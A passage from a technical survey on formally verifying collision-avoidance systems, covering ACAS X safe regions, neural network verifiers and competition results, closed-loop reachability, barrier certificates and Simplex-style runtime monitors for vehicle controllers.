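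In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table indirectly. For each advisory, they derived a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near mid-air collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera and then compared them with the table.

To derive a region, they took the weakest response that complies with the advisory. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more must accelerate upwards at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the weakest response, the aircraft follows a parabola while accelerating at exactly g/4, then a straight line while climbing at exactly 1,500 ft/min. Every other compliant path lies on or above this one. An intruder is therefore safe if it is always more than 100 ft below this path or more than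 500 ft to the side of it.

Suppose two aircraft fly level and head-on at the same altitude, and one pilot receives this advisory. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft reaches the required climb rate after about 3.1 s and is 100 ft higher after about 5.6 s. The advisory is safe only if the intruder is still more than 500 ft away then. In one version of the comparison, the pilot can take 3 s to react and accelerate in the wrong direction at g/3 during that time. In that worst case, the aircraft needs about 17 s to climb 100 ft above its original altitude.

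The proof covers any sequence of advisories, as long as each is safe when issued. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) wrote each region in two ways and proved them equivalent. One is a formula that quantifies over all future times, which suits the proof, and the other is a list of plain inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. They also proved that a three-dimensional encounter reduces to one in a vertical plane if both aircraft keep a constant horizontal course.

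### What the comparison found

In the 2015 comparison with a 3-second reaction time, 97.7% of the table's grid points passed or had no safe alternative. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the check although another advisory would have passed.

The percentage makes the table look somewhat better than it is, because it groups states that no advisory can rescue with the safe ones. In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues put the number of such unrescuable states at 10 to 13.5 billion, depending on how the pilot responds. When they limited this check to the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory already in force, they again found about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those states.

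In one counterexample from 2016, two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and approach each other at 200 ft/s, so they pass after 20 s. The intruder starts 600 ft higher and descends at 1,500 ft/min, while the aircraft with ACAS X climbs at 1,980 ft/min. If both continue, they cross altitudes while still far apart and pass with about 560 ft of vertical separation. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at g/4, the aircraft gains only about 68 ft more and the intruder descends to within about 32 ft of its altitude, so the advice causes a near mid-air collision.

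The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour independently in simulation and was already correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues had reported a similar "do not climb" case in 2015, caused largely by the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would pass each other.

Most of the counterexamples were less serious. The comparison assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X is designed to start with mild advice and strengthen it if necessary, so its designers regarded many of the results as false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. They repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of delay and acceleration, which took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. The number of counterexamples dropped to between 32 million and 899 million.

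These remaining cases matter more because a later advisory may come too late. In one of them, the aircraft are 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft apart vertically, both are descending, and they are closing at only 90 ft/s. A climb would have worked, but the table's advice is to maintain the descent. The aircraft receiving this advice is already descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the strongest descent ACAS X can request, 2,500 ft/min, is not enough to escape.

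Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary, so a counterexample is not necessarily dangerous. Passing at every grid point also doesn't prove the whole table safe, because interpolation can make an advisory the best choice in the middle of a cell even when it is not the best at any corner. The comparison also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for instance near the ground. For these reasons, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The proof made this test possible by replacing the simulation of endless possible futures with a calculation at each point.

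The regions also remain valid when the table changes. They can serve as a specification for the neural networks that researchers have trained to replace the table, and a monitor could use them in flight to replace an unsafe advisory with a safe one.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

The 2015 and 2016 proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical rate. The intruder's pilot may well do something else, particularly after noticing the other aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two independent players. The proof must hold for the intruder's worst possible move, even if the intruder is not hostile.

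In the first game, the intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit c, and can change its acceleration at any time. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the aircraft's pilot must choose a manoeuvre without knowing what the intruder will do. The winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c, where a is the acceleration that would be enough against an intruder flying straight. Even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction at c, the aircraft accelerates away from it at a. The old formula for the safe region therefore still works, as long as the target climb rate is relative to the intruder.

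This requires an aircraft that can out-manoeuvre the intruder. If the intruder can accelerate at g/4, the pilot must respond at g/2 instead of the g/4 that ACAS X assumes. The aircraft must also keep accelerating at c after reaching the target rate, in case the intruder is still accelerating. No aircraft can keep increasing its climb rate indefinitely, so the guarantee is realistic only for short encounters.

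In a separate game, the intruder controls the horizontal closing speed, up to a maximum, but cannot turn around and chase the other aircraft. Cleaveland and colleagues did not combine the two games, so no proof covers an intruder that turns and climbs at once. They did extend the vertical game to safeable advisories. KeYmaera X took 18 seconds to check the proof for an intruder flying straight. The safeable version with a climbing or descending intruder took about 23 minutes and 2,782 proof steps, many written by hand.

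In the earlier work, every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids a collision, but in the game, a safe advisory guarantees only that the pilot has some way of avoiding one. A pilot who complies half-heartedly may still collide with an intruder that manoeuvres. Cleaveland and colleagues did not compare the ACAS X table with their new regions, so their result gives conditions for safe advice but does not show whether the system's advice meets them.

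### When an assumption fails

| | Car and stationary obstacle | Jeannin and colleagues | Cleaveland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Software decides at least every T seconds; brakes deliver at least B | Pilot complies within a set delay and with a minimum acceleration | Pilot responds at once, follows the winning strategy and can out-accelerate the intruder |
| Sensing | Exact distance and speed | Exact positions and velocities | Exact relative position and velocity; intruder's acceleration unknown |
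| Other party | Obstacle stays where it is | One intruder, flying straight at a constant vertical rate | One intruder, with limited vertical acceleration or limited closing speed |

When one of these assumptions fails, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome depends on the remaining margin. Suppose the car in the running example measures the obstacle as exactly 29.1 m away and accelerates for half a second, as the rule allows. If the distance is correct but the brakes then deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. If the brakes work but the obstacle was a metre closer than measured, the car hits it at about 3.5 m/s. An engineer can allow for sensor error by subtracting the largest possible error from every measured distance before applying the rule.

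The proofs of Jeannin and colleagues do not cover an intruder that starts to climb, although the aircraft may still miss each other. The game covers that case as long as the intruder's acceleration does not exceed c. Neither approach covers a second intruder. The assumption about how pilots respond may be the hardest to guarantee. A proof that a system's advice is safe does not apply when a pilot follows a controller's instruction instead. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

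## Verifying a neural network controller

A control envelope allows a set of commands, and a neural network can choose the exact one. An engineer then needs to know whether the network ever chooses a command outside the envelope. For a small network, a program called a verifier can often determine this for a range of inputs at once.

### Bounding the output of a network

Networks for control mostly consist of *ReLU neurons*. Each one takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. It outputs the result z if z is positive and zero otherwise, which is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

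A verification query specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier must prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the range, or find a *counterexample*, an input for which it does not.

Suppose a toy network has one input x and two neurons, and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This equals |x|, so the output lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A verifier has to prove the weaker claim that the output never exceeds 1.5 over this range.

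The simplest method is *bound propagation*, which computes a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The sum could equal 2 only if x were both 1 and −1, but the method doesn't rule this out because it ignores that both neurons depend on the same x.

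*Branch-and-bound* splits the input range and bounds the output on each part separately. If x lies in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so the sum lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [0, 1], the first outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the sum again lies in [0, 1]. The two parts cover every input, so the claim holds. Zero is a good place to split because a ReLU neuron's output is linear on either side of it. If the bounds on a part are still too loose, the verifier splits it again. In larger networks, it often splits on the sign of the sum entering a neuron instead of on a network input.

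Better verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines, which preserve the dependence on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of exactly 1, so no split is necessary. For the lower bound, the verifier can choose any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of them stay under ReLU(x). Taking x under the first neuron and 0 under the second gives a lower bound of x, which can be as low as −1. Taking x/2 and −x/2 gives 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN, which won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, tunes these slopes automatically. The α in its name refers to this tuning, and the β to how it incorporates the splits into the bounds.

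The slack in the lines adds up from layer to layer in a deep network, so splitting is still necessary. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the contest, uses tuned lines and never splits. It proved 54 properties on a standard set of aircraft queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

### Why the worst case is hard

If the bounds leave the signs of n neurons undecided, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds usually rule out nearly all of them early, but no known method is fast on every network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that network verification is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, and that finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

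The usual way to show this is to encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause in a list, such as "p or q or not r", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 in the one case where that clause fails (p and q are 0 and r is 1) and 0 in the other seven. With one such neuron for each clause, the sum of their outputs is zero exactly when every clause is true.

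A network also accepts fractions, which the puzzle does not allow. A second output can detect fractions by using ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which, for p between 0 and 1, is zero only at the two ends. Both outputs can then be zero at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

The 2026 competition included 100 networks made from such puzzles, with up to 100 letters each. Four tools solved all of them. Verification is NP-complete, so there is no easy guarantee that it will be fast, but this is of little use in predicting how long a particular controller will take to verify.

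### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Julian and Kochenderfer explain in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) that its table of scores was too large for the memory of certified avionics, and that a neural network version took up about a thousandth of the space. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

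In 2017 the program Reluplex made it possible to prove properties of these networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, to ReLU neurons. Its developers checked properties that any sensible network should have, such as advising a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Some queries took days, and some never finished. ReluVal, another early tool, combined bound propagation with splitting, which is now the dominant approach.

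Ladner and colleagues gave each verification tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. α,β-CROWN took only about two seconds on many queries. Reluplex is therefore mainly of historical interest, although its ACAS Xu test case is still in use.

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164, or 93.8%. It had also won in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it finished ahead of several tools that had been in development for years.

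The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the benchmarks. A "parameter" is one trained number, such as a weight.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
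| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall solve rate of 93.8% slightly overstates the tools' ability, because almost a third of the queries concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network posed no difficulty, while 77 queries remained open for vision transformers with less than a thousandth of its parameters. Difficulty depends a good deal on how much of the input may vary, and also on what the network computes. Some of the VGG-16 queries vary only a single pixel. Transformers multiply quantities together and contain other curved functions, which straight lines fit less well than they fit a ReLU.

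### Trusting the verifier

A verifier is software and can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof looks like a true one. The organisers therefore awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties. Agate, an early prototype, received 955, largely because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94, and α,β-CROWN received one.

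A tool is penalized only for errors that somebody can expose. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but this is weak evidence that all its proofs were correct. The designers of those queries had filtered out most of the ones with counterexamples, so few false proofs could be exposed, and ACT was penalized on two other benchmarks.

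Rounding causes subtler problems because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer on the vehicle rounds every result. In a set of 50 queries about cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These total 51, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one query. The rules allow this when a counterexample violates the condition only to within a tolerance of 0.0001. For a safety limit, the simplest remedy is to prove a slightly stricter condition than the vehicle needs. A more general remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

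### Why correct advice can still end in a collision

These queries all concern the network by itself. One of the original ACAS Xu properties requires the network to advise a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network can satisfy this property for every input and still advise the turn too late, or reverse it a second later. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks.

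Suppose a verifier proves that the network in the running example brakes fully whenever the obstacle is less than 10 m away. At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to stop. If the network starts braking only in the last 10 m, it satisfies the property, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

A proof of collision avoidance has to include the vehicle's motion. The most direct method is to compute the reachable set step by step. A program starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network can give in them, and works out where the vehicle could be one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. It rounds outwards at each step, so the computed set always contains the true one. If the computed set never includes a collision state, the vehicle will not collide.

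Julian and Kochenderfer used this method on two open-source systems that they modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Compressing the VerticalCAS table from 1.22 GB to a 103 KB network preserved the table's advisory 94.9% of the time, so a safety proof for the table would not cover about one decision in twenty. They proved both network systems safe within stated limits on how the aircraft accelerate or turn, and found possible collisions when they loosened those limits. The proofs also assumed that VerticalCAS faced only intruders in level flight and that both aircraft in HorizontalCAS flew at fixed speeds.

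### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed all 45 ACAS Xu networks over the full range of aircraft speeds. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, so control switches between networks during an encounter.

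The analysis assumes that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A real system has to cope with worse conditions, but it should at least be safe under these favourable ones.

The method rounds the state to a grid before passing it to a network, for example position to the nearest 500 ft, speed to the nearest 100 ft/s and heading to the nearest 1.5 degrees. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so it behaves like a table, and a program can look up an entry by running the network. This avoids reasoning about the inside of the networks.

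The search works backwards from collisions. Bak and Tran divided the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 ft of each other, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group and each possible last command, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on those states, keeps the ones where a network gives that command, and repeats the step from there. If no states remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

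The search found paths to collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way. In a more worrying case, the intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving clear of its path, and the networks turned the aircraft back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the measured bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

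Random simulation is much worse at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in which the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, and fewer than one batch in ten would be expected to contain a collision. In all the simulated collisions of this type, the aircraft with ACAS Xu flew at 343 ft/s or less, while the backward search found a collision at 964 ft/s.

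Since most failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, they also tried a restricted case in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The program checked 3.7 million groups in about 32 minutes and proved that no path in this case leads to a collision. But the proof applies to the system with rounded inputs. An operator could make it apply to the real software by adding the same rounding there, though this would reduce performance somewhat.

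A larger gap is that the proof checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft each fly at 1,200 ft/s and meet head-on, they close at 2,400 ft/s and cross the 1,000 ft collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the collision states, but the published proof does not do this.

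### Turning a proved envelope into a query

The backward search has to track the aircraft through every second of an encounter. A proof in differential dynamic logic covers the motion for any length of time, and VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, uses such a proof to reduce the problem to checking individual network outputs.

The envelope from the previous section permits a command only if the car can still stop after obeying it for one cycle. The verifier searches for a distance and speed at which the car can still stop now, but the network gives a command that the envelope forbids. With decisions every half second, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s for one cycle needs 29.1 m in total to stop. If the network commands this acceleration 25 m from the obstacle, that state is a counterexample. If no counterexample exists, every command lies inside the envelope, and the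 car avoids the obstacle however long it drives. Unlike "brake within 10 m", this property comes from a proof about the car's motion rather than someone's idea of sensible behaviour.

Such queries contain nonlinear terms, like the v² in the stopping distance, and the verifiers available in 2024 accepted only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic. It bounds each nonlinear term above and below with linear pieces, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to an ordinary verifier. These bounds can produce false alarms, so Mosaic checks every reported counterexample against the exact formula. This check takes little compute because a ReLU network is linear near any one counterexample. For the aircraft study below, expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

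They applied this to VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLU neurons each, using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. The intruder flew level, and the study left out the output "clear of conflict". VerticalCAS uses a different network for each previous advisory, which gave eight cases:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 |
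| Do not descend | Safe | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

The safe cases took about 20 minutes each. The unsafe ones took 3.5 to 5.5 hours because the program listed every unsafe region instead of stopping at the first. An engineer can use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback must take over. In one of the encounters, a pilot already climbing on the system's advice receives an order to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

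The two safe results have no time limit, but they don't show that the whole system is safe, because control passes to another network as soon as the advice changes, and that network may be one of the six unsafe ones. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even in the two safe cases. As with the ACAS X table, some of the unsafe regions may be less serious than they look, because a later advisory might still help.

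A smaller study in the same work shows why good average performance is poor evidence of safety. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship, and it did very well in ordinary tests. The verifier showed that the network was unsafe in large parts of its input range because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

The method needs an envelope that has already been proved. In 2024 it also needed a special tool for nonlinear conditions, but that need is easing. A new standard query format, released in 2026, can express such conditions. The 50 cruise control queries mentioned above use this format, and α,β-CROWN resolved all of them.

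### Closed-loop tools in 2026

The results of Bak and Tran date from 2022 and those of Teuber and colleagues from 2024. The yearly ARCH-COMP exercise, in which developers run their closed-loop tools on shared problems, gives the best view of the current state of the field. Sasaki and colleagues report that in 2026 developers ran four tools on 12 problems. All four tools compute reachable sets forwards from a given set of starting states.

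| Problem | Network | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst permitted pilot response | 9 networks with 5 layers of 20 | 10 s | Proved for one of four initial vertical speeds, refuted for three |
| Quadrotor rising to a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | One tool proved it in 33 s, another in 58 min |
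| Spacecraft obeying a speed limit while docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

Each study in this section trained its own networks for the VerticalCAS design, so the studies' results do not contradict one another.

The car problem is easy, although it looks the most encouraging. The cars start at least 79 m apart at about 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at only 2 m/s². The proof covers only the first five seconds, and at the end of them the front car is still travelling at more than 20 m/s. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise control system has to be safe for the whole trip.

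Longer periods are difficult to verify because each step overestimates the set of reachable states, and the next step starts from that enlarged set. In the docking problem, simulated spacecraft behave well, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computes grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target. Balancing a pole on a cart is also hard to verify because the network acts 50 times a second for ten seconds. Only CORA verified this controller, and only after the range of starting states was cut to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

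Splitting the starting states helps but increases computing time. The tool that took 58 minutes on the quadrotor divided them into 1,024 boxes. A third tool could prove the property only for a range of starting states one hundredth as wide in each dimension.

How a network is trained can affect verification time more than the choice of tool. One test problem, in which a robot must reach a goal without touching an obstacle, comes with two networks of the same size. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states. Engineers who intend to verify a controller should therefore plan for verification before training starts.

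Progress on verifying closed loops has been much slower than on verifying networks alone. The list of solved problems hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. One of the four tools, JuliaReach, became two to four times as fast on several problems, while the other three took about as long as before. None of the controller networks has more than about a thousand neurons or more than 12 inputs.

### Learning the proof as well as the controller

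VerSAILLE borrows its invariant from an existing proof. For many vehicles nobody has worked one out, and researchers then train a second network to supply it. The result is a *barrier certificate*, a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

- h is zero or more in every permitted starting state;
- h is negative in every state that breaks the safety limit;
- if h is zero or more now, it stays so under the controller.

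A vehicle that starts with h at zero or more can then never break the limit. The margin 2Bd − v² from the car's proof is one such certificate, and a person can find it by hand.

During training, a program samples many states and adjusts the weights wherever a condition fails. This produces a candidate rather than a proof, because the conditions may still fail between samples. A verifier must then check them for every state in the operating range. If it finds a counterexample, the developers can add it to the training data and try again. The great advantage over reachable sets is that the verifier doesn't have to follow the vehicle for minutes while its bounds grow, because the third condition concerns only what happens next from each state.

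Cersyve, the certificate benchmark in the 2026 competition, combines the certificate, the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limit into one network. An ordinary verifier can then check the certificate with one query that has two conditions on the output. The control tasks have between two and six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six. The benchmark supplies each certificate both before and after fine-tuning, which presumably explains the equal numbers. SuperSimple, which never splits, refuted the invalid certificates but could not prove any of the valid ones.

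A related benchmark, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling as the drone moves and so shows that the drone settles at its target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck resolved all 80 queries, with 68 proofs, and no other tool proved any. To keep the query simple, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. The proofs are about that approximation, so an engineer would have to bound its error before applying them to a drone.

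In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that nobody had verified learned certificates in continuous time for anything beyond very simple linear controllers. Certificates that consider only one control step at a time had been verified for more complex controllers, but they only approximate the motion between steps. The 2026 results are a clear advance for small systems, but they do not yet show that the approach works for a vehicle with dozens of state variables. The certificate has to be right everywhere, and each extra variable adds another dimension to search.

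### Perception and driving models

A single colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains more than six million numbers, while the closed-loop problems have at most 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when they analyse the network alone, but the claims they prove are much narrower. For an image classifier, the usual claim is *local robustness*: the label of one picture stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof applies only to that picture and versions of it within that limit.

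Even these claims require simplified networks. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The object detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used design, that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has most of its network replaced by a much smaller one. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 claims about it. Each claim is that at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the object after a small disturbance. No tool proved any of the claims about the traffic-sign classifiers.

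Developers can train image networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list results for networks that classify tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. When each pixel may change by two brightness steps out of 255, one such network classifies 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove robustness for 66.0%. The figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5% when the permitted change is eight steps, which is still far less than the change caused by fog, glare or a dirty lens.

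Finding faults in a neural network is easier than ruling them out. The competition's query set with the most inputs, about 1.2 million, came from Collins Aerospace. Four tools solved all six of its queries, each time by finding a counterexample. Developers of a large perception network can therefore use a verifier to search for failures long before it can prove that there are none.

A closed-loop proof for a camera-based controller would also need a model of the image the camera produces in every vehicle state. One benchmark uses an image generator with a handful of inputs as this model, so proofs on it hold only for images the generator can produce. Neither competition included a network that drives a car from camera images.

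## Building a runtime monitor with a fallback

The *Simplex architecture* is the best-known design for keeping an unverified network within safe limits while the vehicle runs. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running system without endangering it. An untrusted controller, now often a neural network, normally drives the vehicle. A trusted fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe but does little else. A decision module monitors the vehicle's state and switches to the fallback before it is too late for the fallback to prevent an accident.

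### Choosing the fallback

Engineers choose the fallback first because the rest of the design depends on it. It must bring the vehicle into a state where it can safely remain indefinitely. A car or a hovering drone can stop. For an aeroplane, which can't stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace, and for a spacecraft, entering an orbit that stays clear of other objects. In the running example, the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² until the car stops and then holds the brakes.

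The designer next works out the states from which the fallback can succeed. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2B), or 18.75 m at 15 m/s. A computer can check such a formula almost instantly, but for a vehicle with dozens of state variables it may be impossible to find one. The decision module can instead simulate the fallback from the current state and check whether it reaches a safe end state without breaking the limit. Simulation works better for complicated vehicles and changing surroundings. But its predictions become less accurate further into the future, and a simulation that checks only separate moments can miss a violation between them.

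### When to switch

If the monitor checks every T seconds, it may leave the network in control only if the fallback could still stop the car one cycle later, whatever the network does in the meantime. This is the condition for accelerating from the proof of the car's control rule. We can rearrange it as

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2)

The first term is the stopping distance. The last bracket is the distance the car covers in one cycle at full acceleration. With A = 2 m/s² and B = 6 m/s², the factor in front of that bracket is 4/3. It is greater than 1 because a car that has sped up needs more room to brake. The table shows the distance below which the monitor must brake.

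| Speed | Stopping distance | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 0.5 s | Check every 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 20.8 m | 29.1 m | 40.1 m |
| 30 m/s | 75 m | 79.0 m | 95.3 m | 116.3 m |

A monitor that checks less often has to leave more room to brake. At 15 m/s, one with a half-second cycle has to intervene about 8 m earlier than one with a 0.1-second cycle, so it will more often override a network that was about to brake anyway.

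T must include every delay from one decision until the next takes effect. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s but the brakes take another 0.2 s to respond, T is 0.3 s and the distance rises from 20.8 m to 24.9 m. T must also be the longest possible delay, not the average. If a calculation usually takes 0.1 s but occasionally takes 0.5 s, the engineer must either use 29.1 m or add a timer that triggers the brakes whenever the result is late.

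A common mistake is to check the network's predicted path for collisions instead of the fallback's. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler et al., 2023) points out that many systems keep the untrusted controller in charge as long as its own predicted path is free of collisions for some fixed time. Suppose the car's monitor looks one second ahead and the network keeps the car at 15 m/s. The monitor detects no collision until the obstacle is 15 m away. The fallback then brakes fully, but the car still hits the obstacle at almost 7 m/s. The log of such a crash would show that the monitor detected the danger and the brakes worked. A longer look-ahead may only hide the fault. Two seconds is enough at 15 m/s, but at 30 m/s it covers only 60 m, and the car needs 75 m to stop.

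### Handing control back

An *unlatched* design returns control to the network as soon as the switching condition allows, while a *latched* one waits for a separate release condition. Unlatched designs can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call *chatter*. Suppose a faulty network always outputs full acceleration, and the monitor, which runs every 0.1 seconds, takes over when the car is 20.7 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s. It brakes for one cycle. The car is now slow enough to meet the condition again, so the network accelerates for one cycle. That uses up nearly all the spare distance, and the monitor then has to brake almost to a standstill. The car stays within its limit, but the switching jolts the passengers. Hobbs and colleagues note that chatter can also wear out actuators and interrupt other onboard equipment.

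A latched design might return control only when the car has 5 m more distance than the switching condition requires. In this example the car would brake to a stop, because braking at exactly 6 m/s² keeps the spare distance at about 2 m. If the obstacle is another car that then drives away, the distance grows and the network regains control. Some latched systems wait for a person to reset them. The drawback of latching is that a brief false alarm can stop the vehicle altogether.

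### Getting the monitor from a proof

An engineer who copies a switching condition into software by hand may make a mistake, and the real vehicle may not behave like the model in the proof. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses both problems. It starts from a model already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, the language of the car's proof. The condition to check is whether the model allows a run from one observed state to the next. The theorem prover translates this condition, step by step, into arithmetic that a computer can check while the vehicle moves, and proves the translation correct.

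For the car, a monitor of the controller accepts a commanded acceleration only in these cases:

- it is −B;
- it is zero and the car is standing still;
- it lies between −B and A, and the distance satisfies the switching condition.

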